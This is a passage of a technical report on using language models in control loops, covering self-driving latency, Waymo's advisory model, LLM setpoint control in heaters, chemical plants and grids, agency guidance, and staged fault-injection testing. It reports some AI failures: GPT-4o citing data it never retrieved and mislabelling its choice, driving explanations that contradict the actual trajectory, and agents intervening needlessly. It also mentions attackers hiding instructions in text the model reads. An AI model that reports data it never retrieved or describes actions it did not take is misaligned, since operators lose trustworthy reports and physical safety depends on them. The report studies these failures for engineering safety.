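Several differences help explain why the slowest figure is 40 times the 99 milliseconds. On the DGX Spark, the model wrote about 10 tokens a second, compared with nearly 600 in NVIDIA's test. Jeon and colleagues gave it 16 images from four cameras, while Cao and colleagues mostly used two front cameras. The paper tests models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but NVIDIA's timing table doesn't list the size used. Each response time therefore applies only to the combination of model, code, inputs and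 hardware tested.

If each call took four seconds, the car would have no trajectory to follow for 1.6 seconds between plans. A trajectory based on images from time zero arrives at 4 seconds and ends at 6.4. The next one, based on images from 4 seconds, doesn't arrive until 8. Jeon and colleagues consider four seconds impractical for real-time driving, but acceptable if a lighter model drives the car in parallel.

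The text also needs a firm length limit. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo 1 wrote between 11 and 20 tokens, but the software allows 256. If the model failed to stop, it would write for 25 seconds on that computer. The researchers kept the default limit because a lower one might impair the reasoning. In a car, the software would have to stop the model much earlier and use a trajectory from another source.

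Alpamayo 2 Edge writes out its reasoning only when needed, which saves computation in routine driving. Calls with reasoning take longer and occur in difficult scenes, so engineers have to plan for the longer delay even if those scenes are rare.

Reasoning models in self-driving cars can write before they act without taking seconds or minutes. A specialised model can write forty tokens in less than a tenth of a second, but that is only a sentence or two, too little to call tools or compare several plans at length.

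Public evidence that self-driving cars use reasoning models in production is limited. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* presents Alpamayo as an open teacher model that developers can use to train smaller models for cars. Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in May 2026, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA suggests using it offline as a teacher, an evaluator or a source of labelled data. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*, Uber's robotaxi project in Munich uses NVIDIA's self-driving software, but that doesn't establish that a model writes its reasoning in those cars.

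### Whether the reasoning text improves the driving

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models in three ways and compared them. One predicted only a trajectory, another also predicted short action labels such as "yield", and the third wrote its reasoning first. Each model made six predictions per scene. The table shows the average distance in metres, over six seconds, between the recorded path and the closest of the six predictions. "Route" means the model also received directions.

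| Model and test | Trajectory only | With action labels | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion parameters, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, route, challenging scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The text reduced the error in every row, and the largest reduction was 13 centimetres, in the challenging scenes. The action labels alone achieved about half of that reduction, and nearly three quarters of the larger model's reduction. A label takes far fewer tokens than a sentence, so it may be the better choice when time is short.

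In these tests the car followed a recording, so a bad prediction did not affect its motion. The researchers therefore also let the model drive in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives and renders new camera views as the car moves. They chose 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. A conventional MPC controller followed the model's trajectories, and a run ended when the car left the road or came too close to another road user.

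| Result in AlpaSim | Trajectory only | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| The same, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

With the text, the car left the road in about 8 runs instead of about 13. NVIDIA's paper also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but across 75 scenarios that is a difference of less than one run. The last row barely changes. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test shows little about how the model negotiates with drivers who react to it.

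Cao and colleagues also ran the model in a test car that drove through city streets without human intervention. They don't report the distance or number of trips, so the test shows that the model can run in a car but not how often it fails.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on explanations and how much came from writing them while driving, because the third model did both. If most of it came from the training, developers could leave out the text on the road and save 70 milliseconds per decision. Testing the same trained model with its text switched off would help settle this.

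Another experiment shows that better explanations don't necessarily lead to better driving. The researchers trained the smallest model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and added the rewards one at a time. A large reasoning model graded the explanations from 0 to 5, and simple rules checked whether each explanation described the same manoeuvre as the trajectory.

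| Rewards | Grade of the text | Text matches trajectory | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Good reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All of these, plus safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only good reasoning, the explanations improved greatly, but they matched the trajectories less often and the path error rose slightly. Rewarding safe trajectories directly reduced close encounters the most. In one scene, the model trained without these rewards wrote that the car should accelerate after a stop sign, but its trajectory had the car stop halfway and stay there.

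Even with all the rewards, the text didn't match the trajectory in about one case in six, although some of these were texts the rules couldn't interpret. A safety filter therefore has to check the trajectory itself, because a filter that checked only the explanation could approve a plan to yield while the car drove on.

Jeon and colleagues' experiment suggests that the exact wording of an explanation has little influence on the car's path. Alpamayo 1 normally writes a separate explanation for each trajectory it proposes. The researchers had it write one for all six trajectories. In AlpaSim, the car then travelled 137 metres on average before its first failure, compared with 132 metres with separate explanations. The prediction error rose only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres. Sharing the explanation, together with some improvements to the code, cut the time for six trajectories from 13.3 to 4.1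 seconds. Every trajectory still had an explanation, so the result doesn't show that the car would drive as well without one.

Kim and colleagues ranked the parts of Alpamayo 1.5's network by their estimated contribution to each of its two outputs, text and trajectories. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of the network's 36 layers and diverged after that. Removing only the parts that mattered least to one output damaged the other.

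Kim and colleagues' pruning results support both sides. When 24% of the model's parameters were removed, their method preserved 94% of the model's score on questions about driving scenes. Other pruning methods preserved far less, but the best of the resulting models still drove about as well. When 30% were removed, reasoning collapsed under every other method, and driving also deteriorated much more than under theirs. But heavy pruning can harm both abilities at once, so the loss of reasoning may not have caused the worse driving.

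A good score in AlpaSim doesn't require a large reasoning model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving network with 68 million parameters that takes only camera images and outperforms both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the simulator. It has about 150 times fewer parameters than Alpamayo 1.5, and its training took less than a day on one server with eight GPUs. Larger models have also gained little in AlpaSim. In NVIDIA's test on 913 scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super drove 1.50 ± 0.13 kilometres between failures, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for a smaller Alpamayo 1.5 model, so the ranges overlap.

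Reasoning text therefore seems to improve driving somewhat in difficult scenes, but the evidence comes mainly from Alpamayo's own developers. There is a weaker case for using the text to explain what the car is about to do, because the text often doesn't match the car's actions.

### What Waymo's language model contributes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses its language model only as an adviser. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that work side by side. A fast one combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes from the camera images. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. According to Waymo's slides, the language model passes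 on internal features as well as written descriptions and reasons.

In one Waymo example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a planner that considers only free space would drive past, but the language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes another case, a police officer giving hand signals at a collision. The post calls vision-language models "too slow for real-time control", but a faster computer would solve only that problem, because the post also says that they lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own.

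The full models are too large for the car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says this layer also uses AI, which makes it harder to verify than the simple filters discussed earlier. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again.

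Waymo has by far the most road experience of the systems in this section. In 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, it reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This is strong evidence for the system as a whole, including its sensors, maps and fast planner. It doesn't show how much the language model contributes, because neither post compares the car's driving with and without the model. Neither post gives the model's response time either, so outsiders can't calculate how far away a burning vehicle would have to be for the model's advice to arrive in time.

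### What happens when every car asks for advice at once

Remote staff also advise Waymo's cars. When a car's software is uncertain about a situation, it can send a person a request to confirm what the car should do, while continuing to drive. This is the event-triggered calling described earlier, with a person in place of the language model.

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

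Waymo's account doesn't describe what the cars did while they waited. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) mentions videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. One car that stops until it gets an answer causes little trouble, but many can block a street, even to emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

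Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 50 advisers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. On a normal day they receive 20 a minute, and nearly every car gets its answer in about 30 seconds. If 150 requests arrive each minute during a power cut, the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 500 ahead of it and waits five minutes, even though each adviser works as fast as before. Response times measured on a normal day would not have shown this risk.

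A language model that serves many machines has the same weakness. A storm could set off alarms in hundreds of buildings within a minute, and all of their agents might call the same provider. Engineers who treat slow calls as independent would badly underestimate the risk, because the event that prompts the calls also slows them down. The operator therefore has to check what happens if every machine switches to its fallback controller at once.

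Waymo responded partly by reducing the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began sending every car information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. One message to the whole fleet can replace thousands of separate requests. An operator with many agents could similarly add information about a known disturbance to every agent's instructions, or to the conventional rules that decide when to call the agent.

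The comparison between remote staff and a language model has limits. A provider with spare computers can start more copies of a model within minutes, but a company can't train more advisers during a power cut. A model can also process many requests together, so its response time may rise gradually until the server is full. A model that runs inside the car, like Alpamayo 2 Edge, has no shared queue.

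A shared language model may also spread mistakes more widely than people do. Fifty people will sometimes judge the same junction differently, so one person's error usually affects only a few cars. A model that misreads a dark traffic light as a clear road may give every car the same wrong advice within seconds. It could therefore avoid the backlog and still cause a fleet-wide failure, unless each car checks the advice against its own sensors before acting on it.

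## Language models that set targets in plants, buildings and power grids

A controller for a heated building can take much longer to act than one for a car, which may have only seconds. Suppose a house is at 20 °C with the heating off, it is 0 °C outside, and the difference shrinks with a time constant of 50 hours. The house cools by only 0.03 °C in five minutes and 0.4 °C in an hour. Many chemical plants also change slowly, because their vessels hold large amounts of liquid and heat. Operators revise the targets for such equipment every few minutes or hours, which leaves a language model time to reason.

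| Task | Typical period | Slow enough for an agent that takes 40 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a valve | Seconds | No |
| Grid frequency response | Seconds, with the full response within about 30 s in continental Europe | No |
| Economic dispatch of power stations | 5 minutes in many US markets | Yes |
| Building heating | 5 minutes to an hour | Yes |
| Plant optimisation | About an hour | Yes |

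A power grid has both fast and slow control tasks. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall at once, and other generators and batteries have to respond automatically. A slower system can handle economic dispatch, the task of deciding how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost.

An emergency can develop between target updates. A reactor with hourly targets, for example, can overheat within minutes, so engineers also have to compare the agent's reaction time with the process safety time. Conventional optimisers already work at these slower timescales, so the experiments have to show what a language model adds.

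### Controlling heaters directly

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had GPT-3.5 control two small laboratory heaters. The model had to hold their average temperature at a setpoint while a fan kept cooling one of them. It was an in-loop policy because it chose the power for each heater. Other agents checked whether each proposal would bring the temperature closer to the setpoint and stay within the power limits, and returned failed proposals to the model.

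| Average error, in degrees | PID | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical heaters | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Simulated heaters | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The model's average error was 35% higher than PID's on the physical heaters and nearly three times as high in simulation, so Vyas and Mercangöz are generous in describing its performance as similar.

On the physical heaters, the agents took an average of 34 seconds to settle on an action, with a range of 11 to 73 seconds. Some of this delay arose because the heaters kept running while the agents revised a proposal. The next readings then no longer matched the agents' predictions, which led to further revisions.

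The physical runs were also hard to repeat, because the starting temperatures and room conditions varied. The researchers therefore built a digital twin, which simulated the heaters and paused while the model was working. The average response time fell to 12 seconds. But a simulation that pauses can't reproduce the temperature drift during the model's reasoning, which was the main difficulty on the physical heaters.

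Some of the mistakes were errors in physics. In one example, a model ignored heat losses. In another, the predicted temperature after 30 seconds was 3.3 degrees too high, although the heater should have warmed by only about half a degree. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model can hand such calculations to a solver. But if a newer model took 34 seconds to respond, the readings would still change before it answered.

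The greenhouse in *Large Language Models for Control* was a box about half a metre wide, with a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. GPT-4o controlled it either by itself, with a database of earlier runs, or with a separate model that predicted the temperature. All the versions could follow a changing target. The paper compares them only with each other, so it doesn't show whether PID or MPC would have done better.

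The language model made the goal easy to change. When the researchers added an instruction to use the fan less, every version did. Some versions then cooled the greenhouse too slowly when the target temperature fell, because the fan was the main way to cool it.

The published logs, which include the model's rationales, show two failures. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to consult an earlier run but never retrieved the data. It cited "historical data" anyway and turned on the fan, although the greenhouse was 2.6 degrees too cold. In the other, the target was 30 °C, and the prediction model forecast 30.08 °C at full heat and 28.93 °C at 80%. GPT-4o chose 80%, citing a risk of overshoot, and the log wrongly lists that option as the closest to the target. The paper presents this decision as a success. Ordinary software could have prevented both mistakes by blocking any action when data was missing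 and by comparing the forecasts itself.

### Choosing and tuning conventional controllers

*Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, by Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, placed the language model a level above the controllers. In a simulated house with a heat pump, four controllers trained by reinforcement learning each proposed a heating power every five minutes, and the language model picked one of the proposals. The score rewarded comfort and penalised the use of expensive electricity. The table shows the average score over ten simulated days.

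| Who chose the controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 232.7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 231.3 |
| Nobody; the best single controller ran all day | 221.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 208.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 204.5 |

GPT-4.1 beat the best single controller by 5.1%. This difference is unlikely to be chance, because a comparison over the same ten days gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 18.4 points. The two smaller models did worse than the best single controller.

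The prompt also listed the score that each proposal would earn in the next step. One line of code could pick the highest-scoring proposal, and the study doesn't test whether GPT-4.1 did better than that. It also doesn't report results for PID or MPC, although its design allows both. The 5.1% result therefore shows that switching between learned controllers can help, but not that the switching needs a language model.

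The results also depended on the token sampling settings. Llama scored about 198 to 200 at temperatures near zero and up to 206 at the highest temperature tested, while Mistral did best at low temperatures. In another version, the model blended two proposals instead of picking one. With the loosest sampling settings in that version, the software fell back on a default controller in 9.3% of steps because Llama failed to give a usable answer. An operator who changes the model has to find suitable settings again.

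Response time was no obstacle. The language models took 1 to 3.3 seconds on average, about 1% of the five-minute interval at most.

In a roll-to-roll machine, which pulls film or foil over a series of rollers, the tension can change within a fraction of a second. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a conventional controller to regulate the tension and a language model to retune the controller's gains between test runs. Software simulated each change and applied it only if it respected the motors' limits, reduced the error and still worked when the machine's properties differed somewhat from the simulated ones.

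| Tension error, in newtons | Before retuning | After retuning | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the tension in one section | 2.36 | 1.04 | 1.62 |
| Speeding up the machine tenfold | 1.67 | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The retuned controller beat MPC in both tests, but the "real" machine was itself a simulation with different parameters, and Li and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work. The language model also had two or three rounds of feedback from that machine, and the study describes no such retuning for MPC. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the feedback rather than the model's judgement.

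The simulation used for checking had parameters that were deliberately wrong by 8% to 50%, to test whether the method could cope. The original controller had an error of 0.38 newtons in that simulation but 2.36 newtons on the "real" machine. Such a check can reject bad gains, but engineers still have to watch the first run closely.

### Setting targets in simulated chemical plants

A distillation column separates a mixture by repeatedly boiling and condensing it. It is hard to control because making the top product purer also affects the bottom product. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, set the purity targets for both products every five minutes in a simulated column, and a model predictive controller tracked those targets. The baseline was the same kind of controller without the language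 model.

When the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point, the agent's accumulated error was probably no more than 36% of the baseline's. But the agent's error was about ten times the baseline's when the column had to recover from a disturbance.

A likely explanation is that the MPC relied on a linear model, which becomes less accurate away from normal conditions. An agent can compensate by adjusting the targets. After a disturbance, however, the existing targets are usually still right, so changing them mostly adds error.

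Rosenthal concludes that MPC should remain the default and that a language model should step in only when the plant needs a new plan. Even that role needs more evidence, because the comparison leaves out nonlinear MPC, a conventional remedy for an inaccurate linear model. Rosenthal also tested a second language model, Nemotron 3 Super, and confirmed the weakness against disturbances but not the advantage with new targets.

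Rosenthal also tested a gate that simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and blocked any that would break one of nine limits. In some runs, the agent had let the purity drift off target and stay there. The gate reduced the worst accumulated error in one condition from 11.5 to 0.77 but didn't bring the column fully back to its target. Adding one line to the prompt worked better, cutting the number of runs that stayed off target from six in ten to none.

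In a larger test, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred because the required purity was exactly at a safety limit. The slightest deviation counted as a violation, so even a well-behaved agent could hardly operate there. Unless the engineer leaves room between the target and the limit, the gate will block good decisions along with bad ones.

Human operators usually decide what to do when a disturbance pushes a whole plant outside its normal range. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested a language model on this harder job. The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a reactor and the equipment around it. It is unstable without control. PI controllers updated the valves every 36 seconds. The language model could act when an alarm sounded or at a check every two hours, but never more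 than once in 15 minutes or 12 times in 48 hours.

The model could adjust nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had designed in advance, start one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down in an orderly way, or do nothing. It could not move valves directly. Software simulated changes to setpoints and loops for six hours and rejected any that left too little margin in pressure or temperature, or that would cause a shutdown the plant would otherwise avoid. If the model's one revision was also rejected, the software did nothing.

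Across three families of models, the agents stabilised the plant after almost every disturbance that shut it down under its basic controllers. They also identified causes that a table of rules had missed. But Alhazmi chose only disturbances that a full set of conventional advanced controls could handle, and the agents could switch those controls on. The agents could therefore match the conventional system at avoiding shutdowns but not beat it. Their diagnoses are a better reason to use them, because an operator needs to know what has failed as well as how to keep the plant running.

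Some agents intervened when the plant would have recovered by itself, and some reached a correct diagnosis but later abandoned it. At low reasoning effort, they misdiagnosed faults. When decisions are at least 15 minutes apart, there is little reason to shorten the reasoning.

A series of changes could also destabilise the liquid level in one vessel, because the software checked each change only on its own. The check was otherwise better than any real plant could have, because it used the exact plant state and disturbance from the simulator instead of less certain sensor readings. The simulation also fixed the delay before each action at three minutes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model's answers arrive irregularly.

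### Offices, data centres and power grids

Evidence from occupied buildings is scarce. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), covers fifteen papers on control.

Only two of the fifteen, both from one research programme, controlled a real office with people in it. They reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks, with a human in the loop. That figure alone doesn't show whether a conventional optimiser would have saved as much.

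Guillen-Perez, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, in *Sustainable Control of Geo-Distributed Datacenters*, trained a language model to imitate a reinforcement-learning controller. Every 15 minutes, the model decided which of three simulated data centres should run incoming computing jobs, and when. Each response took about a quarter of a second.

| Controller | Carbon per day | Energy cost per day | Longest delay of a job |
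|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: use the cleanest electricity | 24,637 kg | $10,131 | 112 min |
| Original learned controller | 22,912 kg | $8,974 | 1,095 min |
| Language model | 22,511 kg | $8,817 | 355 min |

The language model did slightly better than its teacher on carbon and cost and greatly shortened the longest delay, though the simple rule kept delays even shorter. The researchers then asked it to minimise cost without sending any jobs to California. It adapted within minutes and reached a daily cost of $7,671. Retraining the original controller took at least 48 hours of GPU time and brought the daily cost to $7,615, less than 1% lower.

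This is good evidence that a language model can follow a new instruction more easily than a learned controller can. The study doesn't compare the language model with MPC, which would be a tougher comparison because an engineer can often add such a restriction to an optimiser without retraining anything.

The model could also explain why it had sent jobs to a particular site, though it wrote each explanation after the decision, in response to a separate prompt. An operator can check the figures in such an explanation, but it is harder to establish whether they were the reason for the decision.

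Recent grid studies mostly combine language models with conventional solvers, and all four of the following use simulated networks:

- In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent interprets an operator's request and calls a solver to calculate the voltages and power flows.
- *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes a mode in which the language model proposes changes to the output of power stations and a simulator tests them.
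- *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) has a model suggest up to three extra lines to disconnect during a planned safety shutoff, and compares it with a small neural network.
- In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026), a language model gives feedback to a learned controller that sets power output once an hour.

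The last of these uses a conventional optimiser as its reference, and the software package in the grid-planning study includes several optimisers for the same kind of problem. There is little to gain from having a language model do the same arithmetic. It could be more useful for translating an operator's request into a calculation, or for suggesting options when the usual calculation finds no acceptable solution. Neither use requires the model to control the grid, and these studies include no closed-loop data from a live grid.

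### An agent at a working particle accelerator

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that works with the control system of the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California. The facility accelerates electrons to produce X-rays and other light for more than 40 experimental stations, and its control system has over 230,000 variables. Losing the beam usually stops work for at least half an hour, so a wrong setting can disrupt dozens of experiments.

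The agent can find the right variables, retrieve old measurements, write and run programs, and analyse the results. It writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. It reads data by default, and an operator has to approve any action that writes to the control system. The underlying software can also restrict which variables the agent may change and by how much.

In the published example, a physicist asked how the gaps in certain magnets affect the beam's size. The agent looked up the range of gaps used over the previous three days and wrote a program to move each magnet through that range and back. After each move, the program waited five seconds, then measured the beam five times at five measurements a second. The measurements took about an hour, and preparing them took a few minutes instead of several hours.

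The language model wrote the timing into an ordinary program, which then ran without waiting for the model, so the model didn't have to keep up with those measurements. The operator could inspect the program before it ran, and one approval covered a long procedure instead of a single setpoint.

This is stronger evidence of practical use than a simulation, because the accelerator was in service. Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments* reports that other accelerators, fusion facilities and observatories are adopting the same software. But the time saving comes from typical tasks rather than a controlled trial, and the published account gives no error rate. It also concerns preparing experiments, so it doesn't show that the agent could safely hold the beam steady.

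### The guidance of December 2025

Nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), addressed this kind of use in voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology (OT) means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

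It uses the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing industrial systems into levels, to show where companies use AI or could use it.

| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | Controllers for a process or production line | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
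| 2: Local supervision | Control-room systems for one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Production management and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Company computer systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data |

According to the guidance, companies typically use language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the plant. The guidance is describing common practice and doesn't forbid other uses. The agents that Rosenthal and Alhazmi tested would be at about level 2, where the table lists only predictive models.

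The agencies' strongest warning is that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, citing safety and latency.

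The agencies give other reasons for caution. A model may become less accurate as the plant changes, and engineers may be unable to trace why it made a bad decision. False alarms can distract operators. People who rely on the system may lose the skills they would need if it failed, and an AI system that directly influences control can make a problem worse before anyone notices. Connecting an AI system to the plant also gives attackers another way to attack it, such as hiding instructions in text that the model reads.

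The experiments support much of this advice. GPT-4o acted on data it had never retrieved, and Alhazmi's agents intervened in disturbances that would have passed on their own. A conventional protection system avoids both problems by following a fixed rule, and it can act before a language model has finished processing its prompt. This evidence provides no good reason to give a language model the final decision on an emergency shutdown.

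### Whether slow, reversible setpoints need a human

Requiring a person to approve every change is harder to justify for a heat pump. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day. If each took two minutes to check properly, the checks would take more than nine and a half hours. The person would probably start to approve everything without looking, so the approval step would add delay but little safety.

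Suppose the agent can choose only temperatures between 19 and 22 °C, conventional software enforces the range, and the thermostat returns to 20 °C if the agent stops answering. A bad choice might waste energy or make the room slightly uncomfortable, and the next decision can reverse it. A person can approve the range, the rate of change and the fallback once, then review the results. This seems compatible with the guidance, which advises operators to limit unsupervised control but doesn't ban it. Choosing the setpoint isn't a safety decision either, as long as every temperature in the range is safe for the people and equipment in the building.

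Fewer setpoint changes are reversible than it may seem. An operator can restore a reactor's old temperature within minutes, but can't recover a batch of product that has already spoiled. In a plant with connected vessels, changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together, as they did in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The engineer has to examine how the plant behaves during and after a change, including when the agent makes several changes in a row.

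Cybersecurity is a separate objection, and it applies even when the process is slow. Even an agent that adjusts one office temperature needs write access to the building's control system. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An operator who lets an agent write setpoints gives up part of that protection, and should restrict the connection to the permitted setpoints.

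The benefit also has to justify the added risk. For routine control, none of these experiments shows a language model beating a well-designed conventional optimiser on a physical plant. An operator who already has good MPC would therefore lose little by keeping the language model in an advisory role, where it can still read logs, suggest causes for a fault and explain its recommendations. Letting it write setpoints is easier to justify in a building where nobody has the time or money to build and maintain an optimiser, unless a simple timer or thermostat schedule would save nearly as much.

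## Testing a placement before and during operation

The experiments so far can't establish that an agent is safe at a different plant, where the sensors, valves, prompts and response times will differ. Engineers therefore have to test each placement where the agent will work. They can limit the risk by starting with recorded data and then giving the agent control in small steps. CISA and its partner agencies recommend a similar order, with production equipment last.

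### Six stages of trials

| Stage | What happens | What engineers must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent answers saved prompts | The spread of setpoints is tolerable, and even the slowest answers to fault prompts meet the time limit |
| Simulation | The agent controls a simulated plant | The plant stays within limits and swings die out, even with the slowest delays and the worst plausible plant properties |
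| Hardware in the loop | The real controllers, network and checks run against a simulated plant | The watchdog and fallback act on time when someone unplugs the agent's computer |
| Shadow running | The agent receives live readings, but its decisions go only to a log | Enough decisions pass without an error, by a definition fixed beforehand |
| Human-approved changes | An operator accepts or rejects each decision | The plant responds as predicted, and engineers can explain the rejections |
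| Limited automatic changes | The agent changes one setpoint within a narrow range, while staff are present | The checks and fallback rarely have to act, and results beat those of a simple rule |

The simulated plant has to keep running while the model reasons, unlike Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated heaters.

Shadow running uses real disturbances and real server load. But like replay, it can't reveal a swing that the agent's own decisions would cause, because the existing controller is still running the plant. The simulation is therefore still needed, even when shadow results are good.

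Human approval adds delay to the control loop. If an operator takes two minutes to check a decision, an agent with a worst reaction time of 100 seconds can take up to 220 seconds to respond. In the tank example, answers expire after 60 seconds, so most would expire before the operator approved them. Engineers can run the approval stage with slower, smaller changes, but it then provides little evidence about the timing of automatic operation.

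### Injecting faults

A plant may run for months without a failed sensor, so engineers have to create the faults themselves.

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest delay | Hold back every answer until just before the timeout | The loop still settles |
| Missing answers | Block several calls in a row, then all of them | The plant stays safe until the fallback takes over |
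| Stale data | Repeat an old reading, first with its old timestamp and then with a new one | Software rejects the old timestamp, and a comparison with other sensors exposes the new one |
| Contradictory sensors | Freeze a tank's level gauge while the flow meters show it filling | Software refuses to increase the inflow and alerts an operator |
| Permitted but wrong setpoints | Replace the agent's answers with the worst permitted values, then alternate between both ends of the range | The plant stays within its limits |
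| Many requests at once | Trigger every agent that shares the model | Each agent answers in time, or its plant switches safely to the fallback |

The test with wrong setpoints doesn't involve the language model, so its result stays valid when the model changes. It is also the best test of whether the checks are sufficient without the agent's good judgement.

Stale data deserves particular attention. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replayed recorded tasks to five agents while injecting 12 types of fault into their tools. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result. Retrying raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%, but with stale data it succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten under every remedy tried. These agents worked with software tools,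 so the rates may not carry over to plants. Ordinary software can still detect old data by checking timestamps, and can do so more reliably than these agents did.

Engineers also have to confirm that each fault reached the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two faults that affected a particular tool occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials, because the agent never called that tool at the right time in the rest. The researchers excluded trials without a fault, which left 1,694 of 1,920. Counting the excluded trials as passes would have made the agents look more robust.

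The chance of a fault grows with the number of tool calls. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults with a set probability at each step. At 10% per step, an agent that takes five steps has a 41% chance of at least one fault, so comparing it with a one-step agent would be unfair. The injection software can also cause delays. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) includes a setting that passes every message through unchanged, which lets engineers measure the added delay.

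An agent may recover from a fault by luck. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the true state of the system in one run and not in another, even when the fault and the outcome are the same. An agent that ignored a frozen gauge because a flow meter contradicted it has given better evidence that it can detect the fault than an agent that happened to leave the setpoint alone. The test log should therefore include everything the agent could see after the fault.

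### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation over several calls | Corrections too large for the delay, or new calls that start before earlier corrections show | Whether the swing fades when software halves the corrections |
| Chatter, with the setpoint flipping at nearly every call | Random sampling, or a reading near a point where the agent's decision changes | Whether identical saved prompts also give different answers |
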